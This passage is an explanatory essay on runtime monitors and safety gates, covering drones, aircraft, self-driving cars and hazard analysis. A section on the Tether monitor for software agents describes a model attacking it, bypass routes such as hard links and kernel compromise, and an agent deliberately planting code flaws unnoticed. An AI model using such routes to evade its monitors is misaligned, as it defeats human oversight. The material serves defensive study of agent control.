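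The mail gate has the same limit. A failed attempt to send uses up the agent's single permission, because the gate cannot always detect whether the message got through. The gate therefore guarantees that the recipient gets the report at most once, but not that the report arrives at all. A component that does nothing satisfies almost every safety property, so a proof that a gate enforces such rules is no evidence that the system does anything useful.

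### Holding back and adding actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, studies edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others on its behalf, as well as halt it.

Suppose an agent moves money between accounts, and every debit needs a matching credit. A run that stops after the debit breaks this rule, but a later credit would repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to forbid the debit or risk the agent stopping before the credit. An edit automaton can withhold the debit until the agent issues the credit, and then release both.

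Ligatti and colleagues required a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. (A gate that blocks everything is usually sound but rarely transparent.) They proved that edit automata can meet both requirements for every safety property, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. This contradicted a common belief that monitors can enforce only safety properties, no matter how they respond to violations.

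The extra power depends on the gate being able to delay actions. A bank can hold a debit for a minute, but if the agent needs to see the new balance before it issues the credit, holding the debit leaves the agent stuck. A drone's movement can't be held at all while the gate checks whether to allow it.

Inserting actions has a different limit. A gate can supply a missing action only when a simple program can work out what that action should be. For example, a gate could enforce "always answer eventually" by sending "We are looking into your query" whenever the agent has been silent for an hour. This would satisfy the rule, but it wouldn't give customers the kind of answer they wanted.

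### Rules that compare runs

Suppose a bank's loan model must treat two groups of applicants alike. If the model refuses an application, that run doesn't show whether it would have approved the same application from someone in the other group. Noninterference can't be checked from a single run either, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if some actions had been deleted. Computer scientists call rules that relate several runs hyperproperties.

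Hyperproperties fail Schneider's condition that a policy judge each run separately. Being able to edit a run does not help, because an edit automaton also works on only one run at a time. For example, Ligatti and colleagues mention the rule that a program's encryption keys should be spread evenly over the possible keys across all its runs, which no single key can violate.

The bank can get part of what it wants by changing the rule or the gate. It could keep the applicant's group out of the model's input. A gate can enforce this on every run, but the applicant's postcode may carry much the same information. The bank could also send all its decisions through one gate that tracks the two groups' approval rates and withholds any decision that would push them more than five percentage points apart. This treats the bank's entire history as one long run, in which a violation would show up after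 finitely many decisions. But even equal approval rates do not ensure that similar applicants get the same decision.

A more direct method is to run the model twice on each application, changing the applicant's group the second time, and to withhold the decision if the answers differ. Schneider's theorem does not exclude this, because the gate uses the result of an alternative run, which a pure monitor does not have. The method is practical for a model that reads a form and always gives the same answer for the same form. It does not work for an agent that spends a week exchanging emails with the applicant, because the applicant's side of the exchange cannot be rerun.

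A gate can enforce a rule only if it can calculate from what it observes whether the rule is being broken. It usually can't do this for "never deceive", even though that rule resembles a safety property in that each lie happens at a definite time. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on the facts, what the speaker believed and what the listener is likely to conclude, and a gate usually has only the text. It can enforce narrower rules, such as never quoting a price that differs from the one in the database.

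*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, accepts conditions written in ordinary language and passes them to a language-model classifier. A developer could write the rule against deception this way. The engine would apply the classifier's verdicts consistently, but showing that the verdicts are right would require behavioural evidence.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Halting works well for a program that reads files but poorly for software that is flying an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train, which can safely come to a halt. An aircraft in the air has no equivalent, so a gate that overrides its controller needs another controller to take over.

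Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this purpose in the 1990s. It has an untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, and a trusted controller, which is simple but may perform less well. A switch selects which one controls the system. For a fenced drone, the untrusted controller could be a neural network, and the trusted one a short program that brakes and hovers.

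The switch relies on a set R of recoverable states, from which the trusted controller could keep the drone inside the fence if it took over immediately. In each control cycle, the switch accepts the network's command only if the drone is certain to be in R at the end of the cycle. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over while the drone is still in R, and keeps it there. By induction on the number of cycles, a drone that starts in R never leaves R, and since every state in R is inside the fence, the drone stays inside the fence.

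To build the switch, an engineer has to calculate R. Suppose the drone is flying straight at the fence at speed v, and that it takes a time t for the switch to notice and for the brakes to act. During this delay the drone covers vt. It then slows at a constant rate a and stops after a further time v/a. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2a).

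At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 2 + 40 = 42 metres. The trusted controller must take over while at least 42 metres remain. At 40 metres per second the stopping distance is 164 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The formula assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay. But the argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does, and the network might accelerate the drone towards the fence. If the drone can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it will be travelling at 20.5 metres per second when the brakes act, and it will need about 44 metres to stop. The correction is small here, but it grows with the delay.

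The gate enforces the rule "never be closer to the fence than your stopping distance", which is stricter than "never cross the fence". The stricter rule is necessary because a monitor cannot halt a drone's momentum. Schneider points out that a mechanism which enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but also forbids some harmless runs. For example, the switch may prevent the network from making a turn 30 metres from the fence that it could have made safely. An engineer can make some of that space usable with a trusted controller that turns as well as brakes, but must then verify a more complicated controller.

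Bloomfield and Rushby class such designs as fault tolerance and say they need well-defined safety requirements, because the monitor cannot detect an error without them. In their templates for the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and treat recovery actions separately. For the drone, the simple fence is a behaviour guard. A health guard might detect that a failing motor has reduced the deceleration that the 42 metres depend on.

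### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and broadened it to aircraft more generally in 2021. The standard describes a complex function that developers cannot assure by the usual methods, a monitor that watches it, and a switch that hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects a problem. Developers then concentrate their assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

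In the best-known example, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force began to use on F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

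By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. In one case in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the steep dive that followed.

This is good evidence that the design works in practice, although a count of rescues does not measure how often the system fails when pilots need it. The evidence is also limited to a narrow rule, because the map covers terrain and the system does nothing to prevent a collision with another aircraft.

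The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the mission and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots who fly low for a living would switch off a system that often took the controls without need. Acting at the last possible moment makes the system nearly transparent, in Ligatti's sense, to pilots who are flying properly.

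### A policy engine for software agents

Software agents can have gates of the same sort. *Tether*, from Google DeepMind, presents a reference monitor for agents that run terminal commands (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026). The paper opens with an agent that uploads a harmless status report to a website, then overwrites the report with a company's confidential inventory and repeats the same upload command. The gate should allow the first upload and refuse the second, so it cannot decide from the command alone.

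Tether therefore keeps a confidentiality label for every file and network address, which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in increasing order, and a separate label for whether the contents come from a trusted source. The agent's context, meaning the material it has taken in so far, has labels too. Tether represents everything the agent does as a sequence of 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading. A rule consists of an action, a condition and a verdict. Simplified, the rule for this example is:

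on upload(file, destination): if label(file) is no higher than Public, allow; otherwise deny.

Copying a file also copies its label. After the agent has overwritten the report with the inventory, the report is labelled Sensitive, so the rule blocks the upload. The rule would also block it if the agent had first passed the inventory through ten temporary files. If several rules apply to an action, one denial is enough to block it.

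Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean, so the definitions in their proofs are also the program that makes the decisions. They proved general facts about the language, for example that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial and that rule order makes no difference. They also proved that seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length.

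One of these properties is that Secret data never enter the agent's context. Only two of the 11 actions, reading and receiving data from the network, can raise the context's confidentiality label, and neither can raise it above the source's label. The policy denies both actions when the source is Secret. So if the context's label is at most Sensitive at the start, it remains at most Sensitive after any number of allowed actions. The researchers used a language model to search for the proofs, and Lean checked them.

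### What the engine has to infer

The theorems are about the 11 actions, but the agent types shell commands. A three-word command can start a script that sends a file over the internet, and there is no reliable way to tell this from the command's text. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds its network requests at a proxy, and records its system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). It translates this record into abstract actions and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Because Tether commits the effects it checked instead of running the command again, the agent has little chance to slip in a different action after the check.

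System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether anything from the first file ended up in the second. Tether assumes it did. This again replaces a rule that compares runs with a stricter one enforced on a single run, and it also forbids some harmless behaviour. For example, an agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones, and Tether then treats it as having read them all.

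Nobody has proved the translation correct. If it misses one way of copying a file, the copy keeps too low a label and the verified policy allows the upload. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating chains of file operations, running them in many different ways and comparing Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also had a Gemini model attack the system. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had overlooked hard links (additional names for the same file), among other things. After repairs, the success rate fell to zero, but as Anderson warned about tiger teams, failed attacks don't prove that no flaws remain.

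Tether also relies on the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool and the proxy. The policy is small enough to satisfy Anderson's size requirement, but the whole mechanism is not, since the Linux kernel is many times larger than the operating system he rejected. An agent that compromises the kernel can bypass Tether without violating any of its rules.

In the experiments, Tether stopped all 344 recorded attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands, stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode their policy, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also stopped fewer attacks (89.2%).

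The comparison probably makes Tether look somewhat better than it is. The researchers refined the policy by running drafts on recordings from the same benchmarks, so a new set of attacks might succeed more often. This does not affect the seven theorems, which hold for every sequence of actions.

The restriction to attacks within its scope matters more. It excludes runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can often block but cannot yet analyse, and attacks that break no rule about where data go. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other could be understood only by reading their content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can deliberately add a flaw to it. This is an authorised change to an authorised file, and Tether has no rule about the quality of the new code.

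## Gates that depend on learned perception

The drone's fence needs only a position, which conventional instruments can measure. A self-driving car needs a gate that prevents it from ever driving into anyone. That rule is as easy to write down as the drone's, and the physics is not much harder, but the gate needs people's locations. On a city street, these come from neural networks that interpret data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The Inputs premise, that the gate's data about the world are accurate, then depends on the kind of component that the gate was supposed to make safe.

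### Two models of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby divide what such a system knows into two models. The domain model describes how the world works. For a car, it covers braking, tyre friction, human reaction times and how other road users move. The local model describes what is around the car now, including the road layout, signs and every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. The car uses the domain model to predict how the local model will change.

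Engineers can write the domain model themselves and verify a gate against it. The F-16's collision-avoidance system also gets its local model by conventional means, from a stored terrain map and the aircraft's instruments. In a self-driving car, learned perception builds the local model. If that model leaves out a pedestrian, the gate correctly calculates from it that the road is clear, and the car hits the pedestrian even if engineers have proved the gate's code correct.

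Unlike the drone's fence, a gate that uses learned perception depends on at least one learned component working well. Retraining a car's perception network can therefore invalidate the safety argument for its gate.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that learned perception will never be perfect. Distant objects are ambiguous in an image, especially in rain or fog. Training data have gaps, and networks make more mistakes in unusual situations than in common ones. Networks can also rely on irrelevant clues. For example, a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

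### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded about her. Radar produced the first classification below, and lidar produced the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
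|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

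The system reported no sensor faults, and it detected the pedestrian in plenty of time to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres from her, travelling at 44 miles per hour. At 2.6 seconds, it was still roughly 50 metres away. Uber limited how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, but the car could still have stopped in about 41 metres.

The system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. Without that history, it could not tell that the woman was walking across the road, so it assumed that she was stationary or, once a classification had lasted a moment, that she would follow the lane as a vehicle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The local model therefore contained a series of new objects, and until the last second and a half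 the system did not predict that any of them would be in the car's path. The domain model contributed to the failure because it had no rule for the way she was moving.

If Uber had added a formally verified gate that read this local model and braked for anything on a collision course, it would not have braked until 1.2 seconds before impact, or perhaps 1.5. At 1.2 seconds about 22 metres remained, too little for the car to stop within Uber's limits.

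Uber's system recognised an emergency at that point, but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Its design ruled out braking as hard as possible just to soften an impact. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian.

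The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking with separate sensing, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these figures probably overstate its real performance. They still suggest that a simple guard with separate sensing would have helped far more than a verified guard that relied on Uber's perception.

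### Which guards engineers can assure

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore classify guarded systems by what the guard depends on. In an assuredly guarded system, such as the fenced drone, the guard uses no machine learning for perception or action, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings. The table below gives their verdicts on the main arrangements for a system whose perception and driving both use machine learning.

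| Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | Unassured | Nothing checks the learned components |
| Conventional check on actions, using the main perception | Unassurable | An error in the local model misleads the check as well |
| Check on actions, using its own diverse perception | Unassurable | Nobody has assured either local model, and nothing compares them |
| Check on actions, using one local model built by diverse perception systems | Weakly assurable | Diversity gives some reason to trust the model |
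| Conventional backup guard | Assured | The guard needs no machine learning |
| Backup guard plus a check that uses the main perception | Assured | The backup provides the assurance, and the check reduces how often it has to act |
| Backup guard plus a check that uses the jointly built model | Assured | As above, with better grounds for expecting the backup to act rarely |

"Assured" here applies only to what the backup guard enforces. A car with an assured guard against forward collisions can still be hit from the side after it pulls out of a junction.

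The third and fourth rows differ less than their verdicts suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that giving the guard its own perception should make the car safer, but they know of no way to show how much safer. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so the guard and the system it checks may both miss the same pedestrian. The car also gets more false alarms when the two local models disagree. Combining everything into one model avoids that problem but can introduce other errors. Uber's system combined radar, lidar and cameras, and its way of switching priority between them contributed to the changing classifications. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor method, but nobody knows how to assure the better ones either.

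Bloomfield and Rushby prefer perception that starts from the local model, predicts what the sensors should report next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, such a system might infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it, add the truck to the model and slow down. This should help in a case like Tempe, because the model would give the system a basis for tracking one object while its label changed. They claim only modest confidence in the approach, enough to reduce the demands on a backup guard but not to replace one.

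### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal rules for a car's gate are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper starts from five rules of ordinary driving: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. It then expresses them as mathematics that a program can check.

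The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose a car follows another in the same lane. The front car may brake suddenly at up to a rate B. The rear car takes a time t to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's speed is w, the safe distance is

vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

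or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while stopping. For illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 29 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has time t to react and must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room for this response. The rear car therefore never hits the front one, by induction over successive unsafe periods. The car applies such rules to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit, so it need not analyse every combination of movements. *Slow Down, Move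 Over* (2023) proves collision avoidance in a theorem prover, but only for movement along the road.

These proofs depend on the values of b and B. The rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, so the designers have to assume a value for B. A very high value makes the rule safer but leaves gaps that disrupt traffic. In the extreme case, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example requires a 54-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values, but the proof no longer holds if a driver ahead brakes harder than the agreed value.

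Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would have collided while slowing down. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car might, and Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the exception.

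RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident for which its rules would hold it responsible. This is weaker than a guarantee that the car will avoid every accident, which is impossible because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, the car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian then steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them without breaking any rule. The car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly run out. It could not drive through a city without some assumptions of this kind.

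Even this weaker guarantee does not cover hardware failures, software bugs or sensing mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe two dangerous kinds of sensing mistake: a miss, in which the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a ghost, in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. In the example above, if perception misses the danger by reporting that a stationary car is moving at 20 metres per second, the formula allows a gap of 29 metres when the car needs 54. A ghost may make the car brake hard with another car close behind. To make such mistakes very rare, the researchers propose a majority vote among three sensing systems based on different technologies, which they assume seldom fail together.

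RSS would have required Uber's car to brake if its local model had been accurate, because the pedestrian, though she had no right of way, was already in the road when the car was far enough away to stop. But the local model was inaccurate, so even a perfect RSS checker using it would probably have let the car continue until it was too late. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of RSS and similar rule sets whenever the checker shares the main system's perception, as in the second row of their table. The proof is structural evidence that the rules work on accurate data, but showing that the data are accurate requires behavioural evidence.

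### A network paired with a conventional stack

Some cars on sale today combine a learned driving model with conventional software. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving decisions, does most of the driving. NVIDIA, which developed the software, runs what it calls a classical safety stack in parallel. The company claims that this stack adds redundancy and safety guardrails, and that the wider safety system containing it ensures that the car operates within defined safety parameters.

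How much this pairing can establish depends on how the two stacks interact. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's automated driving software, explained that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's. If that is the whole arrangement, the classical stack is a second source of proposed paths, and the component that compares them is the gate. That component needs a local model to judge which path is safest. A classical stack that could veto any path it found unsafe would be a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, but it would also need a local model.

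NVIDIA does not explain in its announcement whether the classical stack builds its own local model or uses machine learning to perceive. "Classical" may describe only how it plans. The classical stack belongs in the second row of the table if it shares the network's perception, and in the third or fourth if it has its own learned perception. According to RoboHorizon, the car has no lidar and everything runs on a single chip, so the two stacks also share some potential causes of failure. Tariq's remark that the car usually prefers the network's path is little help, because safety depends on the rare occasions when one stack has missed something.

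The CLA currently also has a human safeguard, because its system is Level 2 and the driver has to supervise it all the time. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco reported in October 2026 that Mercedes had launched the system in China and North America and planned to introduce it in Germany at the end of the year, still at Level 2. The safety argument for this car can therefore rest partly on an attentive driver, but drivers can fail to pay attention, as the operator in Tempe did.

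eeNews Europe's *Mercedes Benz and Nvidia Launch Autonomous S Class* describes a version for Level 4, at which the car drives itself within set conditions without supervision. It uses the same kind of pairing of a network with a classical stack, which NVIDIA says is meant to ensure predictable, reliable operation even in unexpected situations. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership in October 2026 and named Level 4 services as an objective. To support a Level 4 safety claim with this pairing, the developers would have to show which dangers the classical stack detects when the network has missed them, not just call the pairing redundant.

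### Simple sensors and crude interventions

A guard can avoid learned perception if it has a much simpler task. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, so a conventional program can brake when an object is too close without having to distinguish a pedestrian from a post. This is the backup guard in the last three rows of the table. Some existing emergency braking systems also use machine learning, so developers who buy one should check how it works.

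The first drawback of simple guards is limited coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, many of which were not forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. One reply is that a car in its last second before a crash can do little except brake or swerve, however it got there. A few simple guards might therefore be enough, if somebody could show that they always trigger the right response.

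A crude guard also raises false alarms. Suppose a cardboard box lies in the road. The main system recognises it and plans to drive over it, but the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid such interventions, the main system has to anticipate the guard and give up some safe manoeuvres. Designers may also be tempted to weaken the guard, as Uber did with its one-second delay, during which a car at 43 miles per hour travels about 19 metres.

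Nuclear power stations deal with a similar problem by putting an intermediate system between normal control and emergency shutdown. It corrects most problems early, so expensive shutdowns are rare. A car could have a learned safety layer in the same position. This layer might not recognise the box either, but it could change lanes well before the emergency brake was needed. The claim that the car will not hit an obstruction ahead would still depend on the conventional guard, and the learned layer would support only the claim that emergency stops are rare enough for passengers to tolerate. This is probably the best use of a guard that nobody can fully assure, although it adds no protection against dangers that the conventional guard cannot detect.

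### A guard for each set of conditions

A guard can intervene less often if it has more information about its circumstances. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as motorways in daylight. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing this domain into micro operational design domains, each with strict limits on conditions such as road surface and slope.

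The RSS formula shows why this would be useful. On a slippery road, the rear car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared instead of 5. If the car ahead has better tyres and can still brake at 8, the safe distance in the earlier example rises from 29 metres to more than 95. A car that always assumed the worst would keep 95 metres on dry roads too, and few people would want to use it. With separate domains, the car can keep the long gap on ice and the short one on dry tarmac. Koopman and colleagues chose not to put probabilities into the formula, because that could undo much of the benefit of a proof. Where a proof is possible within a domain, it is exact, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right domain.

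Bloomfield and Rushby would give each micro-domain its own backup guard. In dense traffic, forward radar with emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, a guard could control the car's speed and use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead. A detector would identify the current domain and select the matching guard.

The detector is now the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that conventional software, or machine learning that can credibly be trusted, might do it. This is plausible for some conditions but much less so for others. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a motorway, but the National Academies give fog and rain as conditions it might have to detect by computer vision. A detector that relies on learned vision will make its own mistakes. If it selects the guard for dry roads when there is ice, the guard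 will work as designed and enforce a gap of 29 metres when the car needs 95. Conditions can also change while the car is braking, for example if it runs from dry tarmac onto a wet patch.

A cautious detector could choose the strictest guard whenever it was unsure, but the car would then drive slowly and leave long gaps. If no guard suits the conditions, the car must not drive itself. Restricting the car to narrow conditions does not guarantee safety, because somebody still has to identify the dangers within them. Uber's car was on an approved route in dry weather and below its maximum permitted speed when it hit the pedestrian.

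### Changing the task

Sometimes a developer can choose a task that does not require the system to recognise people. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares streets with cars and pedestrians but not if it runs on a dedicated, isolated track. Similarly, a conventional guard can keep a robot inside a virtual cage, a fixed area, by measuring the robot's position.

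The Inputs premise then becomes much easier to support, but the safety argument needs a new premise, that nobody is on the track or inside the cage. Walls, locked gates and regular inspections can support this new premise, and none of them depends on a neural network. A hole in the fence would undermine the new premise even if nothing in the bus changed.

The drawback is that the bus can go only where somebody has built a track. That may be acceptable between two airport terminals, but it doesn't help a city that wants driverless buses on its existing streets, where passengers have to cross the road to reach the stop.

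## Whether the permitted actions are safe

A gate can receive accurate data, follow its specification exactly and still contribute to a fatal accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its engines could not reverse their thrust until both main landing legs were carrying weight. The rule guarded against reversal in flight, which can destroy an aircraft and had done so over Thailand two years earlier, killing 223 people. But the crew expected a crosswind and touched down on one leg, and the other leg took weight about nine seconds later. Too little runway was left by then, and the aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, killing two people.

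The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions. Still, the sensors correctly registered that one leg carried no weight, and the software worked as Airbus had specified, so the flaw was in the rule itself. The Sufficiency premise therefore has to cover what happens when the gate refuses an action as well as when it allows one.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers use hazard analysis to connect a gate's rule to a safety claim. They list the losses they want to prevent, work out which conditions could lead to them, and derive rules that keep the system out of those conditions. Without this analysis, a proof that a drone never crosses a line does not show that people are safe from it.

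The older methods are used to identify failures that could cause harm. Fault tree analysis, which engineers developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a part and traces the effects of its failure. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that these methods miss a growing share of accidents, in which every part meets its requirements and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Software is often involved in these accidents because it does not wear out and usually does what somebody specified. A fault tree can include the landing at Warsaw only if someone has already thought of an aircraft landing on one leg of its landing gear.

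Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts first list losses and hazards. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what issues each command, who or what receives it, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask in what circumstances it could be unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command or stop a safe one from working.

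The third step uses a fixed list of four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the fenced drone's braking command, the list might produce these entries:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The drone reaches the takeover point and keeps flying |
| It is given when it does harm | The drone stops in front of a crop-duster that is following it |
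| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A heavily loaded drone brakes too late to stop inside the fence |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The drone hovers at the fence until its battery runs out and it falls |

A team that only asked what happens if the fence unit fails would probably find the first entry and could easily miss the rest.

Leveson describes a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute in which experts applied several methods to a real nuclear plant system. Only the STPA team found the scenario behind an incident that had already happened there. This is encouraging, but it is only one system, and the account comes from the method's inventor. STPA also cannot guarantee a complete list. It gives analysts a systematic way to examine each command, but they still have to think of the losses and know enough about the surroundings to recognise the crop-duster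 as a problem.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at steep nose-up angles they tended to lift the nose even more. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS read the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and pushed the nose down if the reading was too high. If the pilots then trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

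On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight also crashed after a false reading, killing 157.

MCAS was doing what its requirements described. Boeing had rated a mistaken activation "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". Certification rules forbid a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, but the lower rating made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. Late in development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

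The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise a moving stabiliser and counter it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the real flights, the bad reading also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

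In an STPA diagram, MCAS and the pilots both control the stabiliser, and each acts on its own model of the aircraft's state. The pilots' model was incomplete because their manuals did not mention MCAS. One obvious unsafe command is MCAS pushing the nose down when the angle of attack is normal, and the next step is to ask what could cause it. Boeing's eventual repairs address such causes fairly directly. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

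The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence for STPA than it may appear, because a sensor failed and conventional analysis covers sensor failures. Boeing considered this kind of failure but reached the wrong conclusion because it misjudged how pilots would respond. STPA would have made the analysts write down what they expected of the pilots. That would have made the assumption easier to challenge, but someone would still have had to test it. Anyone who applies STPA to the 737 MAX today also has the benefit of hindsight.

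### A correct gate with the wrong number

The same mistake can occur in a gate that consists of one formula. The switch that takes over from the drone's neural network allowed 42 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second, on the assumption that the brakes slow the drone by 5 metres per second squared. Suppose that the engineers measured this deceleration with an empty tank, and that with a full load of pesticide it is only 4. With the same 0.1-second delay, the stopping distance is then

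20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 2 + 50 = 52 metres.

The switch takes over 42 metres before the fence, as its specification requires, but the drone crosses the fence at almost 9 metres per second and stops 10 metres beyond it.

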